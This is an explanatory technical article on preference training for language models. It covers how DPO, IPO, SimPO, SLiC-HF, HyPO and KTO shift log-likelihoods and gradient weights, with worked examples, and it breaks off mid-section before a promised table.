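# Training language models on preferences without paired comparisons, and how different methods shift log-likelihoods and logits

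## Background on logits, log-likelihoods and preference training

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements of its answers, so that it produces more of what people judge good and less of what they judge bad. It comes after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions. In the most common form, a person, or another model standing in for one, picks the better of two answers to the same question. Other methods use single answers, each with its own label or score.

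Whether labels and scores can replace comparisons depends partly on the data and partly on the mathematics of training. In the standard paired method, the second answer provides a baseline for judging whether the first is high or low. It also limits training, because the updates to both answers shrink as the gap between them widens. A method without pairs needs another way to set the baseline and limit the updates. This choice affects how far training moves the model's probabilities, and may affect how much reasoning ability the model loses.

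### From logits to log-likelihoods

A prompt is the text a model receives, and a response is the text it writes back. The model handles both as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every step of a response it computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides the result by the sum over the whole vocabulary. For a token $t$ with logit $z_t$,

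$$\pi(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a large change in logits can change the probabilities a lot or not at all, depending on how evenly it is spread across the vocabulary. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 3 to every logit multiplies each exponential and their sum by about 20, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 3 to only the first logit raises that token's probability from 0.665 to 0.976.

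A response is a chain of such steps. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so the field works with their logarithms. The log-likelihood of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

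$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $y_{<i}$ the part of the response already written. If a model gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the response has probability 0.1 and log-likelihood −2.30. The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. A rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72, and a rise of five nats multiplies it by about 148.

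A response's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. These are never above zero, so adding a token cannot raise the sum. Long responses therefore tend to have lower log-likelihoods than short ones, regardless of quality, and some training methods divide by the number of tokens to correct for this.

### The reference model and the penalty for leaving it

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the traditional sequence of training. Pretraining maximises the log-likelihood of the next token over a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then does the same on a narrower set, often instructions with suitable responses. Preference training adds a way to mark a response as one to avoid, which supervised fine-tuning lacks because it teaches only by imitation.

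Before preference training begins, developers freeze a copy of the model. This reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning, and it stays fixed while training changes the model $\pi_\theta$. Sometimes the right reference model is unavailable, for instance when the responses in a public set of comparisons came from a model that was never released. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) handle this case by fine-tuning a substitute on the preferred response of each pair, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

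The distance a response has travelled is its log-ratio, the log-likelihood under the trained model minus that under the reference:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Every log-ratio is zero at the start. A positive value means that training has made the response more probable.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older route to preference training, assigns each response a reward $r(x,y)$ and looks for the model that maximises

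$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses the model writes. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here equals the average log-ratio over those responses. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that the reward is reliable only for text similar to what the reward model learned from, and that without the penalty the model may produce only a few high-scoring answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that maximizing reward alone can make the model write ungrammatical text.

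This objective has an exact solution. To find it, Rafailov and colleagues divide by $-\beta$, which turns the problem into minimising the average of the log-ratio minus $r/\beta$. They then absorb the reward into the reference model, multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by a constant so that the results again sum to one. What is left to minimise is the KL divergence between the trained model and this new distribution, plus a term that the trained model cannot influence. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best model is the new distribution itself:

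$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A made-up prompt with only three possible responses shows the formula at work, with $\beta = 1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability at the optimum | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.179 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.292 | −0.03 |
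| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.97 |

Here $Z(x)$ is 2.79 and its logarithm is 1.03. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model, so the optimum shifts further, to 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801.

Response B earns a positive reward but still loses a little probability, because its log-ratio is its reward minus $\log Z(x)$, or $1 - 1.03 = -0.03$. In general, a response should gain probability exactly when its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$. This is the exact baseline, and it depends on the prompt and on all the other responses the model might have given. Adding 10 to all three rewards would leave the probabilities unchanged because $\beta \log Z(x)$ would also rise by 10, just as adding a constant to every logit leaves the output of a softmax unchanged.

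Nobody can compute that level exactly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ sums over responses of every length, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ responses of ten tokens alone. Estimating it from samples is possible but takes a lot of computation, as Rafailov and colleagues note.

### From comparisons to the DPO loss

The objective above takes the reward as given, whereas people supply judgements. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

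$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response of the pair, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Under this assumption, no set of rewards can reproduce people's choices if they on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

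In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to comparisons under this assumption. They then improve the language model by reinforcement learning, typically with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which requires the model to generate new responses throughout training. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the procedure is often unstable, and that it is slow largely because the model has to generate these responses.

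Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues turn the closed-form solution round, so that it expresses the reward through the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

They then insert this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. The quantity that nobody could compute is gone. Putting the model in training in place of the optimum and asking it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible yields the DPO loss for one pair:

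$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big),$$

where $h_w$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response and $h_l$ that of the rejected one.

The implicit reward of a response is its log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$, and it replaces the reward model's score. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting, and training raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response by 5 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. The implicit rewards become 0.5 and −0.5, and the loss falls to 0.31. Log-ratios of +15 and +5 would give the same loss, and so would −5 and −15, because the loss is contrastive, meaning that it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios.

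In practice DPO is much like fine-tuning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as training in a "supervised learning-like fashion", with a fixed dataset, a fixed reference model and an ordinary loss to minimise. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO, and matched or improved response quality in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

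### Forms of feedback

Liu and colleagues sort feedback into three forms. Pair-wise feedback is the comparison just described. List-wise feedback ranks several responses to one prompt. Point-wise feedback judges each response on its own, with either a label (good or bad) or a numerical score.

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings of any number of responses. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response overall and then of the best among those that remain. The probability of each choice is given by a softmax over the rewards of the responses still available. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first ranks top with probability 0.665, the second then beats the third with probability 0.731, and the full ranking has probability 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.49. Rafailov and colleagues show that $Z(x)$ cancels here too, again because all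 the responses share a prompt.

Numerical scores show how much better one response is than another, as well as which one is better. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this information by training the model so that the gap between two responses' implicit rewards matches the gap between their scores. The method also extends to any number of responses per prompt, and $Z(x)$ still cancels with suitable measures of distance.

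All of these cancellations need at least two responses to the same prompt. With a single response labeled "good", there is no second reward to subtract, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ stays in the equation. The label shows whether to make the response more or less likely, but the mathematics provides no threshold for when its implicit reward is high enough. KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues propose for single labels, uses an estimated baseline instead.

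Single labels are easier to collect than comparisons. A chat product that shows one answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collects them in ordinary use, whereas a comparison requires a second answer to the same prompt and someone to read both, which usually means commissioning the work. Ethayarajh and colleagues motivate their method by describing comparisons as relatively scarce and expensive, and good-or-bad labels as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect. Real clicks may still be poor training data, because users may click carelessly.

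Preference data can be converted mostly in one direction, from scores to pairs to single labels. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), who propose another loss for single labels in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, train on pairs built from scores. For each prompt, a model wrote five responses, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses. This discarded the middle three responses and the size of every gap between scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues split *n* pairs into 2*n* labelled responses. Labels can't be turned back into pairs when each prompt has only one response.

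### The tests

Mao and colleagues compare training methods on six tests. Two use a language model to judge the quality of chat answers. The other four measure knowledge and reasoning by the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | What it contains | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 500 demanding single-turn prompts from real users | GPT-4o-mini compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4; win rate, with and without a correction for length |
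| WildBench | 1,024 tasks from real users, with conversations of up to five turns | GPT-4o grades answers on a 100-point scale; also an Elo rating, computed from contests between models as in chess |
| GSM8K | School-level word problems in arithmetic | Accuracy |
| MATH | Competition mathematics; here only level 5, the hardest | Accuracy |
| CRUX | Questions about what short programs do | Accuracy |
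| MMLU-Redux | Multiple-choice questions across many subjects, a corrected selection from the older test MMLU | Accuracy |

Arena-Hard originally used GPT-4-Turbo as its judge, but Mao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to save money. Because the choice of judge affects the scores, their win rates can be compared across the methods in their own study but not with Arena-Hard figures published elsewhere.

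## What the second response in a pair does

### The baseline cancels

DPO never has to estimate a baseline, because $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels between the two responses. The term does not cancel in reinforcement learning, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it belongs in the objective that PPO optimises. Leaving it out does not change the best model, but it can make the gradient estimates so noisy that training becomes unstable. Developers can train a second network to predict the term, which is difficult, or subtract the reward of a human-written answer to the same prompt. The second method estimates the baseline from a single sample and is already a crude form of pairing.

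Cancelling the term loses nothing, since adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the optimal model unchanged. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) write the optimum without $Z(x)$ at all:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{p(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

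The three-response example from the background section shows that this is enough. The reference probabilities were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ was 1. People would prefer C to A with odds of 7.39 to 1, so C should be (0.20/0.50) × 7.39 = 2.96 times as probable as A. By the same calculation, B should be 1.63 times as probable as A. Since the three probabilities sum to one, A's probability must be 1/(1 + 1.63 + 2.96) = 0.179, which matches the earlier answer.

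That calculation used comparisons linking every possible response. A real dataset often has one pair per prompt, which fixes only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Probabilities of 0.529 and 0.179 have the same ratio as 0.0529 and 0.0179, with the remainder going to responses that nobody compared. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes both DPO and IPO (Identity Preference Optimization, a related pairwise loss) for keeping this ratio near the reference model's ratio without keeping each response near its own reference probability. This is why a chosen response can lose probability while the loss improves.

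### Why lowering a response needs a brake

Suppose a developer skipped the derivation of DPO and simply raised good responses and lowered bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

For a response of one token $t$, the log-likelihood is $z_t - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Differentiating with respect to the token's own logit gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(t)}{\partial z_t} = 1 - \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = 1 - \pi_\theta(t).$$

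The size of the push on the logit is therefore one minus the token's probability, whether training raises the token or lowers it. The push shrinks as a good token becomes more likely and grows as a bad token becomes less likely. If both tokens start at a probability of 0.5, both pushes start at 0.5. By the time the tokens reach 0.9 and 0.1, the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.9, nine times as large. At 0.99 and 0.01, the pushes are 0.01 and 0.99.

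Mao and colleagues attribute the collapse of models trained on the naive loss to this asymmetry. In their account, each fall in a bad token's probability speeds up the next until the model breaks down. They extend the argument to DPO's instability, tentatively as a hypothesis in the conference version of their paper and more firmly in the preprint.

The acceleration is small because the push can never exceed 1. For a token that starts with a probability of 0.5, the push can at most double, and for one that starts at 0.05, it can rise only from 0.95 to 1. The larger problem is that the push never stops, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever and so the loss has no minimum. If each update moves the logits by 0.1 times the push, then after 100 updates the logit of a token that began at 0.05 has fallen by between 9.5 and 10, which divides its odds by more than 10,000. The next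 100 updates do the same again. In a real model, the same parameters also produce the logits for every other token and prompt, so an endless push on one response can damage unrelated text.

Rafailov and colleagues tried the naive approach as a baseline, which they called "unlikelihood". They kept it for their film-review sentiment experiment but dropped it for summarisation and dialogue, where it produced mostly meaningless text. Their sample summaries of Reddit posts consist largely of the word "when" repeated dozens of times. They attribute this to minimising likelihood without any constraint. The samples confirm that the loss fails, but they don't show whether its push accelerates or merely persists, because either could produce this kind of text.

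An obvious way to do without pairs is to discard the bad responses and imitate the good ones. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with training on pairs. The experiment trained a summariser with 770 million parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, and a separate ranking model judged its summaries against human-written ones. Supervised fine-tuning alone won 45% of the time. Further fine-tuning on the preferred summaries raised this to 52%, while training on the same data as pairs raised it to 83%. Part of the difference may come from length, since the pair-trained summaries averaged 41 words against 31, or from using the same ranking model to select the training checkpoint. But when people compared four systems on 100 posts, they chose a SLiC-HF model's summary as the best 73% of the time, and that of a model fine-tuned on the best of its own samples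 5% of the time. The rejected responses evidently carry a lot of information, but the experiment doesn't show whether they must be paired with the chosen ones, since every method that used them used pairs.

### The brake in four pairwise losses

DPO also raises one response and lowers another, but it multiplies both pushes by a weight that changes during training. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and in DPO $u$ is $\beta(h_w - h_l)$, so the gradient for one pair is

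$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(h_w - h_l)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

The bracket is the naive update. The reference model appears only in the weight, because its probabilities are fixed and have no gradient. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the sigmoid is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 10 nats between the log-ratios in favour of the chosen response lowers the sigmoid to 0.27, a gap of 20 nats to 0.12 and a gap of 50 nats to 0.007. A gap of 10 nats in the wrong direction raises it to 0.73.

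Other pairwise losses use different weights. In the table below, $g = h_w - h_l$ is the gap between log-ratios, $m$ is the gap between log-likelihoods, and $a$ is the gap between average log-probabilities per token.

| Method | Weight on the pair | What happens as the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | 1 if $m < \delta$, otherwise 0 | Full push until the margin $\delta$, then none |
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$ | Fades gradually and never reaches zero |
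| IPO | $2\left(\frac{1}{2\tau} - g\right)$ | Falls in a straight line to zero at $g = \frac{1}{2\tau}$, then reverses |
| SimPO | $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta a)$, with each response's gradient divided by its length | Fades gradually and never reaches zero |

How the weights change matters more than the starting values in the table, because common optimisers such as AdamW divide each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. This largely cancels any constant factor multiplying the loss.

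In SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues set the margin at 1, so the ranking term drops to zero once the chosen response is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. A second term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$, raises the likelihood of a target response throughout training. The target may be a human-written summary or the best of the model's own samples. This term keeps the model near its starting point without a frozen copy in memory. Even so, when Zhao and colleagues trained directly on the human comparisons, the summaries kept getting longer while the ranking loss fell as expected. They suspect the cause was data written by other models, because training on ranked samples from their own model converged.

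Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to avoid assuming that a reward for each response can stand in for preferences between responses. IPO's brake addresses a weakness visible in Kim and colleagues' formula. If the chosen response wins every recorded comparison, the odds in the formula are infinite, and so is the optimal ratio, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is always the case in datasets that record each comparison once. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises the concern that, without a separately learned reward model, DPO loses a source of regularisation and may end up putting all its probability on one answer. DPO's fading weight slows this down a great deal, but the gap still grows without limit, eventually with the logarithm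 of the number of updates rather than in proportion to them, as it does under the naive loss.

IPO stops widening the gap between the two responses at $1/(2\tau)$ nats, and past that point the gradient pulls them back together. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5 nats for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that, because the target is the same for every pair, IPO pushes the responses too far apart when one is only slightly better and stops too early when one is far better. IPO also had lower length-corrected scores than DPO in all four settings that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tested in *SimPO* on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

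SimPO, which Meng and colleagues propose, drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token. They recommend $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and a target margin $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the sigmoid passes 0.5 when the chosen response's average log-probability exceeds the rejected response's by half a nat per token. Dividing by length addresses a bias in DPO, where a longer response receives a larger update because it has more tokens. Mao and colleagues' table of weights omits both this division and the factor of $\beta$. Without a reference model, SimPO's loss doesn't measure how far the model has moved from its starting point. Meng and colleagues nevertheless found that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed low, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of large models.

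A contrastive loss depends on the gap between the two responses, but the shape of the loss determines whether training slows as that gap widens. Kim and colleagues construct a family of losses from the same ratio of probabilities that DPO uses, and prove that all of them push a given pair in the same direction and differ only in how hard. One member, built on an older method of estimating ratios known as KLIEP, has the loss $R + \log R$ with $R = e^{-\beta g}$. Its weight on the gap is $\beta(1 + R)$, which starts at $2\beta$ and never falls below $\beta$, so if the chosen response always wins, this loss keeps widening the gap indefinitely, much like the naive one. In theory it still reaches the right optimum when the data contain the wins of both responses in their true proportions, because the opposing pushes then balance.

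### A pair that differs by one token

Mao and colleagues consider mathematics a hard case for this kind of brake because correct and incorrect solutions often share nearly all their text. They illustrate this with two six-token responses, "First 3 + 5 = 8" and "First 3 + 5 = 7". The model gives the five shared tokens the same probabilities in both, then gives 0.8 to the right answer and 0.05 to the wrong one. The shared tokens cancel, so the log-likelihood gap comes entirely from the last token and is $\ln(0.8/0.05) = 2.77$ nats. Mao and colleagues report a gap of 1.2, apparently using a base-10 logarithm, but the losses use natural logarithms, which make the gap more than twice as large.

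Their argument still holds after the correction. If the reference model gave both responses equal probability, the sigmoid that weights DPO's gradient is $\sigma(-0.277) = 0.431$ at $\beta = 0.1$. This is still 86% of its initial 0.5, even though the model already makes the right answer 16 times as likely as the wrong one. To halve the weight, the gap in log-probability would have to reach 11 nats. With the right answer still at 0.8, the wrong one would have to fall to about 1 in 74,000.

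Raising $\beta$ to 1 cuts the weight to 12% of its initial value at the same gap. But the same $\beta$ applies to every pair in the dataset. Two essays that differ in 100 tokens reach a gap of 2.77 nats when the average token has shifted by less than 0.03 nats, so the higher setting would stop training on them almost immediately. Mao and colleagues cite two remedies from other work: adding a term that raises the likelihood of chosen responses, and deleting pairs that differ too little. Their own loss, BNF, limits the push on each token instead.

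The problem is less general than their argument implies, because the four brakes respond very differently to this pair. The figures below again assume that the reference model rated the two responses equally. They compare each weight with its value when the trained model also rates them equally.

| Method and setting | Share of the weight remaining |
|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 86% |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | 71% |
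| IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | 45% |
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 12% |
| SLiC-HF, $\delta = 1$ | 0% |

SimPO's figure depends on the length of the solution. If the one wrong token came at the end of a 200-token solution, the average gap would be only 0.014 nats per token and 99% of the weight would remain, but SimPO would also divide the gradient by 200.

In this example, both answers follow the same text, so they come from the same softmax, and the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The growing $1 - \pi_\theta$ term therefore cancels, and the bracket in the gradient pushes the logit of "8" up by 1 and that of "7" down by 1, whatever their probabilities. If training on such pairs causes a collapse, the more likely reason at the point where they differ is a constant push that isn't slowed enough, rather than an accelerating one. Making "7" nearly impossible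 after "3 + 5 =" is harmless in itself, so any damage would have to spread through shared parameters to places where "7" is correct. When a solution continues after the error, the later tokens follow different text, so the cancellation no longer holds for them.

### How the reference model sets the brake

All of these figures for DPO depend on the reference model, because the gap $g$ is the trained model's margin between the two responses minus the reference model's margin. At the start of training the two margins are equal, so $g$ is zero even if both models give the right answer 16 times the probability of the wrong one. If the reference model favours the rejected response, its margin is negative, which raises $g$ and makes DPO's updates shrink earlier.

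Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this effect "premature satisfaction". In their example, the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 3 nats higher than the preferred one, and training has reduced the difference to 1 nat. With $\beta = 1$, this change of 2 nats lowers the sigmoid weight to 0.119, less than a quarter of its initial value, although the model still assigns the worse response 2.7 times the probability of the better one. The effect is much weaker at the settings they used for DPO-style losses, $\beta$ of 0.01 or 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same change leaves the weight at 90% of its initial value, and a comparable slowdown needs a change of 20 nats. Changes that large are possible for long responses but rare for short ones.

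Reference models often rank the rejected response above the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues tested three reference models derived from Llama-3-8B on the training pairs of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Even the best of them, which had already been trained on preferences with SimPO, ranked the rejected response higher in about 45% of pairs. Meng and colleagues had earlier found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-likelihood in only about half of the training pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's loss can also reach zero with a pair still in the wrong order, whenever the reference model puts the rejected response ahead by more than the target margin. If the target is 5 nats and the reference model puts the rejected response 8 nats ahead, a model with zero loss still puts it 3 nats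 ahead.

SimPO avoids this by discarding the reference model. Yuan and colleagues' method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), ignores the reference model only when it prefers the rejected response. It replaces a negative reference margin with zero and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In their example, this raises the sigmoid from 0.119 to 0.731, so the update stays large until the model itself prefers the chosen response. With the same starting model and training settings, the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly rose from 55.9% under DPO to 60.4% under HyPO, and HyPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

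They also report an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO on chat tests, but this figure includes the effects of a better reference model and an extra margin of 10 nats. In their ablation on Llama-3, the full method scored 8.9 points higher than DPO, and about 4.7 points of that gain remained after they removed both additions. The change also relies on accurate labels. When an annotator has marked the wrong response as better, a reference model that disagrees is right, and DPO limits the damage because its updates shrink early. HyPO removes that protection and, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, may amplify the error.

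## Learning from one labelled response with KTO

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from individual responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, it matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Its baseline is an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. Updates shrink far from this baseline because the loss uses a curve that flattens at both ends, loosely modelled on one from behavioural economics.

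### From prospect theory to the loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began publishing in 1979, describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. People treat an outcome $z$ as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point $z_0$. If $d$ is the distance between the two, the theory gives the subjective value of a gain and of a loss as

$$v_{\text{gain}} = d^{\alpha}, \qquad v_{\text{loss}} = -\lambda\, d^{\alpha}.$$

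When $\alpha$ is below 1, each further dollar of gain adds less value than the one before. When $\lambda$ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for a typical person were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. With these numbers, winning \$100 has a value of 57.5 and losing \$100 has a value of $-129.5$, so a typical person would refuse to bet \$100 on a fair coin.

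Ethayarajh and colleagues apply this idea to language models by treating a response's log-ratio $h$ as the outcome, measured in nats instead of dollars. Training should leave desirable responses above the reference point and undesirable ones below it.

The original curve is a poor choice for gradient-based training. Its slope grows without limit close to the reference point, which is where training begins, and it hardly flattens further out. One nat above the reference point the slope is 0.88, and 100 nats above it the slope is still 0.51. KTO uses the logistic function $\sigma$ instead, which also bends one way for gains and the other way for losses but levels off at both ends:

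$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(h - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}, \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - h)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}. \end{cases}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve levels off, and 0.1 is the usual choice. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of response counts. The loss is the average shortfall from the highest possible value,

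$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],$$

where $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights matches the label. Suppose both weights are 1, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $z_0$ is 2 nats. A desirable response with a log-ratio of 10 has a value of $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$ and a loss of 0.31. If the same response had the label "undesirable", its loss would be 0.69.

Both weights are 1 by default, but they need adjusting when one label is much more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable responses. With one desirable response for every ten undesirable ones, that means setting $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving undesirable responses more total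 weight than desirable ones.

### The reference point as a baseline

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, that is, the average log-ratio of the responses the model itself would write to the prompt. This choice has a useful property that follows from the optimum in the background section. There, the log-ratio of a response was $r/\beta - \log Z(x)$. Averaging over the model's own responses gives $z_0 = \bar r/\beta - \log Z(x)$, where $\bar r$ is their average reward, and so

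$$h - z_0 = \frac{r(x,y) - \bar r(x)}{\beta}.$$

The term that nobody can compute cancels again, this time because KTO compares the response with the model's average response instead of a rejected one. In the earlier three-response example, the average reward at the optimum is 1.35 and the reference point $z_0$ is 0.32. Response B's log-ratio of −0.03 is 0.35 below $z_0$, and its reward of 1 is also 0.35 below the average reward.

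Computing this $z_0$ would require the same slow sampling as PPO, so KTO uses a shortcut. Within each microbatch, the small group of examples that the hardware processes together, it pairs every prompt with the response to the next prompt and the last prompt with the first response. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{j} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{j} \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad j = (i \bmod m) + 1.$$

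If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 3, −1, 5 and 1, then $\hat z_0$ is 2, and all four examples in the microbatch share it. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matched responses because people often chose them as clear examples of good or bad answers, so their log-ratios are unusually large.

The estimate is biased in several ways. It uses responses to other prompts in place of the model's own, so a request for a pancake recipe may be paired with an answer about tax law, which the model would almost never write. Replacing negative averages with zero pushes the estimate up. If two microbatches average 2 and −1, their true mean is 0.5, but KTO uses 2 and 0, which average 1. Training can also push the estimate down, because the model may learn to make an undesirable response less likely after any prompt, including the mismatched one used in the estimate.

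The cancellation above holds only when $z_0$ is computed for the same prompt as the response. If prompts share one $\hat z_0$, part of $\log Z(x)$ stays in the comparison, so a response can score high or low merely because of its prompt.

How much these errors matter depends on $\beta$. If a response is exactly at the true reference point and the estimate is off by 5 nats, the response's gradient is 6% smaller than it should be at $\beta = 0.1$ and 72% smaller at $\beta = 0.5$, the top of the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for models that already perform well. If the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the desirable responses, the estimate quickly approaches zero, and they suggest fixing it at zero to save computation. When they fixed the estimate at zero for a model that had not been fine-tuned on the same data, accuracy fell by about 4 points on both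 GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

KTO can also run without a reference model if we assume that the reference gives every response the same probability. The baseline then becomes the average log-likelihood of the model's own responses. This saves memory but works less well than the standard version.

### The flat ends as a brake

The gradient for one response shows how hard KTO pushes. Writing $u = \beta(h - z_0)$, it is

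$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1 - \sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

with a minus sign for desirable responses, which training raises, and a plus sign for undesirable ones, which it lowers. The table gives the weight, $\beta\,\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, for $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 2$ nats.

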